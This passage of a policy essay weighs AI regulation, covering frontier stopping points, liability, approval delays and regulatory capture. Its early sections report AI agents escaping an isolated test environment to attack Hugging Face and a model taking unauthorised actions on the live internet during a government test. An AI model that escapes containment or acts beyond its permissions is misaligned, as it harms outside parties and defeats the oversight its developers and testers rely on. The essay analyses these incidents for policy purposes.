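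Pachocki would measure capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A model that has narrowed the next fragment to two equally likely choices has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI has measured this loss for several years on private computer code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1. Developers would agree not to pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

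Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and raised two objections.

- Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the same score can mean different things at different companies.
- Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

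Kaplan's figures support the second objection. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5, respectively, on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from training after the stage that perplexity measures, so a developer could stay within Pachocki's limit and still build a much stronger model.

A shared limit would be a private agreement like the one in the two-company example, where either side gains by cheating. The OpenAI essays name no outside body to check the scores. Kaplan proposes evaluators who work inside the companies, and OpenAI had already begun to admit some. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from within. Verification may therefore be easier to arrange than a common measure. Both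 companies favour pacing frontier development, but a limit agreed between them would not bind Google, Meta or xAI.

### Do lawsuits and markets punish harm?

People who fear over-regulation usually rely on courts and customers to discipline careless companies. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, is a rare case where the outcome is known.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims that the product was defective. Other families sued too. In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No law required it to, although two senators had just proposed a ban. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to it, agreed to settle several of the cases.

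Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3 percent of that value, subject to court approval. The company said its service would continue.

The lawsuits probably made the product safer for children, without a new regulator. But the change came more than a year after the first suit, and only after children had died. The bankruptcy also shows how limited liability works. People with unsettled claims against a bankrupt company have to share what remains with its other creditors. Some of the company's early investors had already taken their profit in a 2024 deal, which bought out their shares and in which Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to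 license the technology. Families could at least pursue Google, which can afford to pay.

Companion chatbots are expensive to run, larger companies offer similar products, and Character.AI must have lost users when it barred teenagers, so it would be wrong to conclude that the lawsuits ruined it. Other companies can therefore learn less from its failure about the consequences of carelessness than it might seem.

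California's suit against OpenAI tests whether older laws can restrain a frontier developer. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and asks for civil penalties and a court order requiring safeguards. It argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that the company put growth ahead of safety. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation. If this is true, a state that relies on general laws may struggle to get the information it needs to enforce them.

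Customers do not seem to have punished OpenAI much. In September, less than two months after disclosing the attack, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had strained its computing capacity, as Siddiqui reported. Market pressure works best when the people a company harms are its own customers. Here the victim was another company, and most subscribers had no reason to fear that a test inside OpenAI would harm them.

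### Would mandatory testing have prevented the incidents?

A rule that merely required developers to test their models would not have prevented these intrusions, which happened during tests, and might even have caused more of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so outside testers can make a similar error of judgement.

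A rule on how to contain tests looks more promising. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and an inspector who checked for an open internet connection could have found the mistake. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case, because OpenAI had isolated its models and they got out through a weakness that nobody knew about. An inspector applying the normal standards of early 2026 might have approved the environment. But California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks. If so, a duty to monitor tests and stop them at the first warning might have prevented the attack.

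A duty to review test records could also have helped. The same outside firm built the tests behind all four Anthropic incidents, the first in January and the others in April or later. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident at the time, it could have checked the firm's other tests before three more organisations were affected. But nobody knows whether a regulator would have thought to require such reviews before the danger became obvious in July 2026. Anthropic had more reason than any regulator to examine those records, but it began only after OpenAI's disclosure.

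## How rules slow or stop useful technology

A rule requiring developers to isolate their tests properly might have prevented several of the 2026 intrusions for very little money. Many rules cost much more, and people also lose out when a product that would have helped them arrives late or never. Most of the good evidence about these losses comes from other industries, because the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk uses have not yet taken effect.

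### How rules cause delay

Compliance costs are the easiest to measure. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young American medical device companies, which spent an average of $24 million to get a moderate-risk device past the Food and Drug Administration and $75 million for a high-risk one. Some compliance spending buys no extra safety. The German bank N26 told Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, that about 90 percent of one assessment under the AI Act overlaps with what German banking rules already require, so its staff would have to document the same controls twice.

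Waiting for approval is expensive even if the product is sound, because the company pays its staff while it sells nothing. A European certificate for a medical device typically takes 19 to 22 months, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026). A frontier AI developer releases several new models in that time. If approving an AI model took as long and covered only the version officials examined, customers would get a model that was already out of date.

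A company may also hold back because it cannot tell what a rule means. Tiplu, which makes software for hospitals, told Hacker and colleagues that it did not know who would audit it under the AI Act, so it struggled to decide which work to do now and which to postpone. Its customers were unsure too, and some asked suppliers to promise that a product met every legal requirement that might apply, now or in the future.

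These costs rise when rules differ from place to place. The software company SAP said it preferred a single European law because "it's easier for us to comply with one act than 27", and contrasted this with the United States, where each state is considering its own approach. A demanding law can therefore save a company money if it replaces many others. For frontier developers, American state laws are less of a burden than their number suggests, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. Countries can also apply a single law differently. The AI Act tells each EU country to set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) warns that the national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently, and that companies may shop around for the most convenient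 one.

The largest losses may come from products that nobody tries to build. Some companies in the study by Hacker and colleagues avoided uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk, even though this meant losing business opportunities.

### Why lost benefits are hard to see

Someone injured by a product is an identifiable victim, often with a lawyer, but when a rule delays a product, the people it would have helped usually never find out. The Mercatus Center's *Maze of FDA Regulations Slows Medical Innovation to a Crawl* makes this point about medical inventions that stayed "on scratch pads" because approval looked too slow and expensive. This difference also affects how officials behave, because one who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain the decision to Congress, while one who delays a good drug for a year will rarely hear from the families of patients who died waiting.

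Patients can sometimes draw attention to the harm from delayed treatments. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand quicker access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon sped up its procedures. Companies also complain when their own products are delayed, and frontier AI developers can do so more effectively than most patients.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women, gives a rough idea of how large an unseen loss can be. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without AI. That is about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers, and the AI did not lead to more false alarms.

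If the women in one country's screening programme developed 10,000 breast cancers a year and a regulator took 20 months to approve the AI, about 16,700 cancers would develop in that time, and screening would miss about 1,100 that it would have found with AI. If late detection proved fatal for one in twenty of these women, the delay would cause about 55 deaths. People would attribute those deaths to cancer rather than to the regulator.

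The one-in-twenty figure is an assumption and could be too high, since some cancers grow so slowly that finding them early does no good. Women in the AI group had 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could have been due to chance. Regulation didn't cause a delay like this in Sweden, because the AI already had European approval when the trial began in 2021.

In 2021, doctors lacked evidence of how well the AI detected cancer compared with radiologists. As far as they knew, it might have found 6.7 percentage points fewer cancers, and using it for 20 months would then have meant missing 1,100 cancers that radiologists would have caught. A delay can be justified if it produces this kind of evidence, but any further delay while the application waits in a queue protects hardly anybody.

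### Apps and investment after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. Like the AI Act, it applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, and it covers very small firms as well as very large ones.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so at least some of the missing apps would have attracted users. The economists estimate that the law will eventually reduce the value users get from apps by 32 percent.

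Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it began its first large purge of outdated ones. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop that year. Janßen and colleagues had no group of unaffected apps for comparison, since the law applies to any company that handles Europeans' data.

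The purge explains the disappearance of old apps better than the shortage of new ones, although the Oxford researchers suggest that Google's stricter reviews also discouraged new apps. Janßen and colleagues have separate evidence from a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. The survey suggests a real effect, probably much smaller than the headline figures, though it could not reach developers who had already given up.

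Venture investment also fell. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who compared deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR, EU ventures made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ventures. The economists suggest that investors were partly reacting to uncertainty about exactly what would count as compliance and whether enforcement would differ between EU countries.

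This comparison assumes that European and American investment would otherwise have moved in parallel, which may be wrong, since the United States cut its corporate tax sharply in 2018. But the fall was larger, at about 31 percent, for ventures that depended on data, which a tax cut would not explain. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test that compared industries with more and less exposure to the GDPR on both sides of the Atlantic. They found a 19.2 percent relative decline in European deals that had American investors and no EU ones. Neither study puts a value on the privacy that people gained, so they show the investment lost because of the GDPR but not whether the law was worth having.

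### Drug approval since 1962

In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe, and removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the average number of new chemical drugs companies introduced fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the new law, using a model based on past sales of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. He fitted the model to the years before the law. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the 1960s, so he attributed the entire fall in new drugs to the law. He calculated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent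 on drug purchases.

Peltzman's estimate of the law's effect depends heavily on a model that used only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs per year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Measured from 27, the later average of 16.1 is a fall of about 40 percent. The rest of the effect he attributed to the law is a recovery that his model predicted but that never happened. His comparison with Britain supports his finding without relying on the model. The United States gained 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

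More seriously, the article leaves out the law's effects on drug safety. Congress passed the law after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, so the disaster did not show that the United States needed a new one. But the new law also gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people, which may have prevented other disasters. Prevented harms can be as hard to see as lost benefits, because nobody can name the people a cancelled trial would have harmed.

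A later reform changed the speed of approval more than the standard of proof. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of the fall in approval times between 1991 and 2002 to these fees. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that patients gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. Patients lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons.

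The gain was therefore at least three times the loss, although the economists converted an estimate of economic value into years of life and did not count patients who survived. Their result supports paying for more reviewers, but it is little help in deciding whether to require less evidence. So it is a much stronger argument against slow approval than against requiring approval at all.

### Medical devices with lighter rules

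The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and between 1980 and 2015 it moved some types to a less strictly regulated class. Companies could rarely predict when this would happen. Rogers compared the devices that moved, before and after the change, with similar ones that did not, and found no sign that the two groups had followed different trends beforehand.

When medical devices moved from the strictest regulatory class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to sell new devices rose by 140 to 315 percent. The starting numbers were small, at about eight patents a year and one new device every two years, according to Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. Moving devices from the middle class to the least strict had a weaker effect on patents, but the prices of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32 percent.

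Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly in the first group of devices, and they fell in the second. Rogers thinks lawsuits are part of the reason. A company could defend itself in court by showing that its device had passed an FDA review, but it lost this defence when the device moved to the lightest class. Safety improved mainly at larger companies, which could not escape a large claim by going bankrupt.

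This is good evidence for the libertarian view that courts can replace advance approval, at least for familiar products such as ventilator tubing. Rogers studied only established types of device, many of which the FDA had moved to a less regulated class because experience showed they were less dangerous than expected. Relaxing the rules earlier, while companies are still discovering how a device can fail, may increase the danger. The study therefore supports lighter rules for an AI tool with a long record, such as software that sorts a clinic's appointments, but gives little support for light rules on a frontier model released last month.

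### Nuclear construction

Nuclear power is a popular example of regulation that made a useful technology too expensive, but safety rules do not inevitably make reactors unaffordable. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, while costs in South Korea, which also regulates its reactors, fell as builders gained experience.

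Eash-Gates and colleagues examined why American reactors became more expensive to build in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). Expenses outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explains only part of that. Regulation may also have raised other costs indirectly, since a builder who has to change a design during construction pays engineers to redraw it while construction workers wait. It is therefore hard to say how much cheaper the reactors would have been under steadier rules.

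After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity and burned more coal to help replace the lost electricity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that this cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. Closing working reactors is more extreme than delaying a permit, but restricting AI raises the same question of what people will use instead. A hospital that cannot use an AI tool will keep using its current methods, which also lead to mistakes.

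### When liability stops a product

Liability, which critics of advance approval usually prefer, can also stop products. Galasso and Luo (2019) studied medical implants in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after patients began having problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants and had far more money. Because implant makers were minor customers, many such suppliers decided that selling to them was not worth the risk.

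Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices, even though the economists Galasso and Luo excluded the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could buy materials elsewhere. This suggests the shortage of suppliers mattered more than a loss of interest in implants. Congress exempted suppliers of materials from most liability in 1998, and implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any injuries those devices might have caused.

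Liability doesn't always have this effect. Galasso and Luo mention two earlier studies, including one of their own, in which greater liability went with more research or patents because companies invested in safer designs. Liability did harm here because it fell on a supplier that could leave the market.

A frontier developer is in some ways a supplier like DuPont, since it sells the same model to thousands of businesses. Suppose a start-up builds a diagnostic tool on an OpenAI model, harms patients and goes bankrupt. If the patients could sue OpenAI for all their losses, OpenAI might stop selling to medical start-ups. That would depend on how much it earns from them, and medicine may be worth far more to OpenAI than implants were to DuPont.

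### Whether rules can encourage invention

French companies must meet extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) to test whether the prospect of regulation discourages innovation. Companies just below the threshold were much less likely to innovate. They also responded less when demand for their products rose, apparently because growth would have brought the extra rules.

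The economists estimate that the French rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4 percent, a loss equivalent to 2.2 percent of consumption. A Cato Institute summary gives slightly higher figures and compares the effect to cutting annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The sharp drop below 50 employees appears directly in the data, but the economy-wide figures depend on a model of how companies grow. They also concern labour rules, which may affect invention differently from product rules.

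Aghion and colleagues also found that the rules discouraged only small improvements. A major invention easily justifies the cost of growing past 50 employees, but a minor one may not. A similar rule for AI might therefore prevent many modest, useful products and few breakthroughs. Losing those products could still matter a great deal if they included most of the software that clinics and small businesses use.

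Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued in 1991 that strict but well-designed environmental rules can push companies to invent cleaner and cheaper ways of working. This is now called the Porter hypothesis. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that the savings more than pay for compliance. The evidence is better for a weaker form. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), cited by Galasso and Luo, found that environmental rules led companies to spend more on research but did not necessarily lead to more patents. Porter did not think all regulation had this benefit. He wrote that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

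*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI. Its best example is aviation, where the chance of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years, while governments made safety rules stricter. Passengers would probably fly less if crashes were as common as they used to be. But engines, radar and pilot training also improved over those decades, and some of that would have happened under weaker rules. For AI, a duty to contain dangerous tests could create a market for better containment tools, but having to file the same document with two regulators would not encourage useful inventions.

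### Europe's experience with AI

Surveys of small companies seem to show that European rules are already slowing AI. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies had delayed a product because of regulation, compared with 44 percent of small American ones. A third of the European companies had removed or downgraded features. The data came from The App Association, a trade group that lobbies for lighter rules and received more than half of its funding from Apple, according to a 2022 Bloomberg report.

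The companies reported delays from regulation of all kinds, and the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems had not started, so the gap of about 16 percentage points is not the effect of the Act, even if every answer was accurate. In addition, 44 percent of the American companies reported delays even though the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

Hacker and colleagues asked fewer people more detailed questions. They held 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025, followed by a workshop with 15 people. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported it. Most participants supported the Act's aims, but companies described longer development times, hesitant customers and sceptical investors. Empion, which makes recruitment software, said customers were nervous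 but still signing contracts. It also complained that companies preparing to comply were losing out to those that ignored the law until someone enforced it.

The interviews show how uncertainty slows a company down, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose participants for their variety, and companies that expected the rules to be expensive had reason to say so while the European Commission was preparing its proposal to postpone the high-risk duties.

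Delays could do the most harm in healthcare. AI medical devices count as high-risk under the Act, but their duties do not start until August 2028, so nobody can measure the effects yet. Europe's existing medical device rules provide some evidence. Azamatov and colleagues cite surveys in which manufacturers reported launching more of their new devices outside the EU first. The founder of Zana Technologies, a digital health company, told Hacker and colleagues that a start-up making a high-risk device has to hire a regulatory officer from its first day. But digital health products and wearables are the fastest-growing part of the European market, and most of them fall into classes with lighter checks. Companies may be choosing those products partly to avoid the heavier rules, although demand for them has also grown. From February 2027, a new EU regulation will limit how long each stage of an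 assessment can take.

American companies have also released some AI products later in the EU than at home.

| Product | United States | EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, a chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, on competition |

None of these delays came from the AI Act. At least one of them benefited Europeans, because Google gave Bard's users more information and more control over their data after the Irish regulator objected. Apple's explanation warrants some caution, because the company was fighting the Digital Markets Act and had an interest in showing customers what they were losing because of the law.

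Scarce capital explains more of Europe's small share of the AI industry than regulation, which critics often blame. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) compares venture investment between 2020 and 2025. American venture funding came to €1.33 trillion, of which 34 percent, or about €450 billion, went to AI. Europe's came to €252 billion, of which 18 percent, or about €45 billion, went to AI. If Europe had devoted the same share to AI as the United States did, it would have invested about €86 billion, less than a fifth of the American amount. Regulation may be one reason investors prefer the United States, but even a fall as large as the 26 percent that Jia and colleagues found after the GDPR would not explain most of the tenfold gap in AI funding.

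The GDPR and the AI Act's high-risk duties affect thousands of companies. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to the largest frontier developers, so a study of small app makers is weak evidence of how those developers will respond. A $50,000 legal bill may lead a two-person company to abandon a project, but it would hardly affect a frontier developer. Rules on a few developers can still affect smaller companies. If a regulator kept a frontier model off the market for six months, every business that planned to build on it would have to wait or use a weaker one, much as implant makers suffered when their suppliers withdrew.

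### Self-driving cars

Driverless taxis are a clear case of AI that had to wait for permits and then turned out to be safe. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel, the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injuries. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show a reduction of about 90 percent. The exact percentages are uncertain because serious crashes are rare and human drivers do not report all their crashes. But American regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, so outsiders can check Waymo's numbers.

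Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. In San Francisco it needed permits from two state agencies, and it could not charge for driverless rides citywide at all hours until August 2023. Part of that delay was due to San Francisco's more difficult streets. New York City did not allow Waymo to test its cars until August 2025, and state law still required a person behind the wheel. If Waymo's cars are as safe as its figures suggest, people in cities that kept them out were injured in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

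But in August 2023 California gave the same permission to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. That October, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. California could act without waiting for a lawsuit because Cruise needed its permission to operate, and the state did not have to stop Waymo too. A permit that expanded automatically after a set number of safe miles would have let Waymo grow sooner and still let the state stop Cruise.

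## How regulation can strengthen large companies and governments

Waymo could wait years for its permits because its owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, could afford to pay for cars and engineers that brought in almost no revenue. A start-up with the same technology might have run out of money first. If rules favour companies that can afford to wait, people who want regulation because they fear corporate power may end up increasing that power. Strong rules also give power to the officials who enforce them, who may use it for other purposes.

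### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it mainly serves their interests. An industry can use the state's legal power to coerce, which no company has, to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer limits on new competitors over cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new companies that then want a share.

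He found examples in transport. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had let no new airline onto the main routes since Congress created it in 1938. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. A limit meant to protect the roads would not have depended on the number of stations.

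Stigler exaggerated when he called this the general rule. ProMarket, assessing the article 50 years later, points out that the United States soon abolished much of its regulation of airlines and trucking, although the established companies supposedly benefited from it. Sam Peltzman, who studied the 1962 drug law, makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he thinks a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large companies. The American banking reforms of 2010, for example, aimed to make banks safer, but they were so expensive to follow that many smaller banks left the market.

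### How a cost becomes an advantage

Suppose that a law makes every AI company spend $1 million a year on lawyers and auditors, and that companies normally keep 10 percent of revenue as profit.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $5 million | $50 billion |
| Compliance cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.002% |
| Profit before the law | $500,000 | $5 billion |
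| Profit after the law | Loss of $500,000 | $4.999 billion |

The law costs the small company a share of its revenue 10,000 times as large as the large company's, and the small company can no longer make a profit. If the law drove 20 such companies out of business, customers who had paid them $100 million a year would need other suppliers. A large company that won a fifth of that business would earn an extra $2 million in profit, twice what the law costs it, so it would have a reason to support the law even if the law made nobody safer.

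The result depends on the cost being fixed. If the law instead cost each company 2 percent of its revenue, the small company, with $5 million in revenue, would pay $100,000. The large one, with $50 billion, would pay $1 billion and would fight the law.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman explain why raising rivals' costs can be more attractive to a leading company than selling at a loss to ruin them. The company doesn't have to give up profit first, and it gains even if its rivals survive, because rivals with higher costs sell less and the leader can charge more. A compulsory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leader.

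In their model, the leader profits from the tactic if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. The price rise equals the rivals' extra cost per unit divided by 1 + *e*/(*s*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the leader's market share. When the price rises, *e* measures how strongly customers cut their purchases and *s* measures how strongly rivals increase production. If *e* is 1, *s* is 2 and the leader has half the market, a rule that costs rivals $10 a unit raises the price by $5, so the leader gains if its own average cost rises by less than $5. If the leader had 80 percent of the market, the price would rise by only $2.86, because rivals would have less influence on it.

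Large companies seem to support costly rules more often than small ones. The economists Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger trained an algorithm to classify more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the company supported or opposed a regulation. Among companies with similar amounts of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support a regulation than those at the 25th. The link between size and support was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mainly fixed. For example, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed federal regulation of tobacco in 2009 while smaller rivals fought it.

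The algorithm misclassified about one report in seven. Large companies may support rules for other reasons, although Macedoni and Weinberger tested several and found none that explained the pattern. They also found that companies with large investments in physical equipment tended to oppose regulation. Frontier developers depend on enormous data centres, so their size alone does not predict whether they will support regulation.

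### Concentration after the GDPR

The GDPR seems to have discouraged some new apps, and it also helped the largest suppliers of web technology for a time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018 and recorded which outside companies each used to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. A week after the law took effect, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

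Both effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration had at first risen by 25.3 percent and was still 6.3 percent above its earlier level. The recovery does not prove that the law's effect was brief. Websites had been adding suppliers for years, and this growth could have hidden a lasting loss. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have returned to their old suppliers because they no longer expected punishment. The economists measured market shares, not prices, so their study does not show whether anyone paid more.

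A website that dropped a small supplier may have trusted Google more to comply with the law. Similarly, a hospital that is held responsible for the AI software it uses may choose OpenAI over an equally good start-up because OpenAI has more lawyers.

### The accusations against OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's Altman (2023) proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Stigler would have expected a leading company to want such a rule. It would have required a company about to catch up with OpenAI to get permission, without affecting a small app maker.

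OpenAI did not keep pressing for it. In May 2025, Altman told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). The company had already opposed California's SB 1047. In 2026 it again asked governments to enact safety requirements. These reversals look more like adjustments to events and to whoever is in power than a consistent plan to keep out competitors.

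The accusation against Anthropic has lasted longer. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. A week later Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic itself had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, he had told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

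Amodei's answer is convincing about SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to get permission. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law probably cost it less than it cost some of its large rivals. But SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework says, which limits how much Anthropic could gain from those rivals' extra costs.

Sacks has a better case against approval in advance. In March 2026 he said his complaint was about a "permissioning regime" for models and chips, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. In August Amodei defended Anthropic on X, writing that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that whether a rule leads to capture depends on its content. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and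 predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sided mostly with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is only partly helpful, because an agency approving AI models would have to decide whether a model is too advanced to release, and health inspectors make no similar decision about restaurants.

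Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge suspect the companies of nearly the opposite strategy. They argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that developers use their own safety evaluations and alignment techniques to steer officials away from binding oversight and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. OpenAI's position on a Massachusetts bill in July 2026 fits this argument fairly well. Anthropic had endorsed a version that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI then endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

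### Do the exemptions answer the objection?

Exempting companies below a revenue or computing threshold mostly solves the problem in the $1 million example, because the company with $5 million in revenue no longer pays. A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on the same compliance work. Governments can also favour small companies in other ways. Stigler himself noted that when the American government rationed imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 percent.

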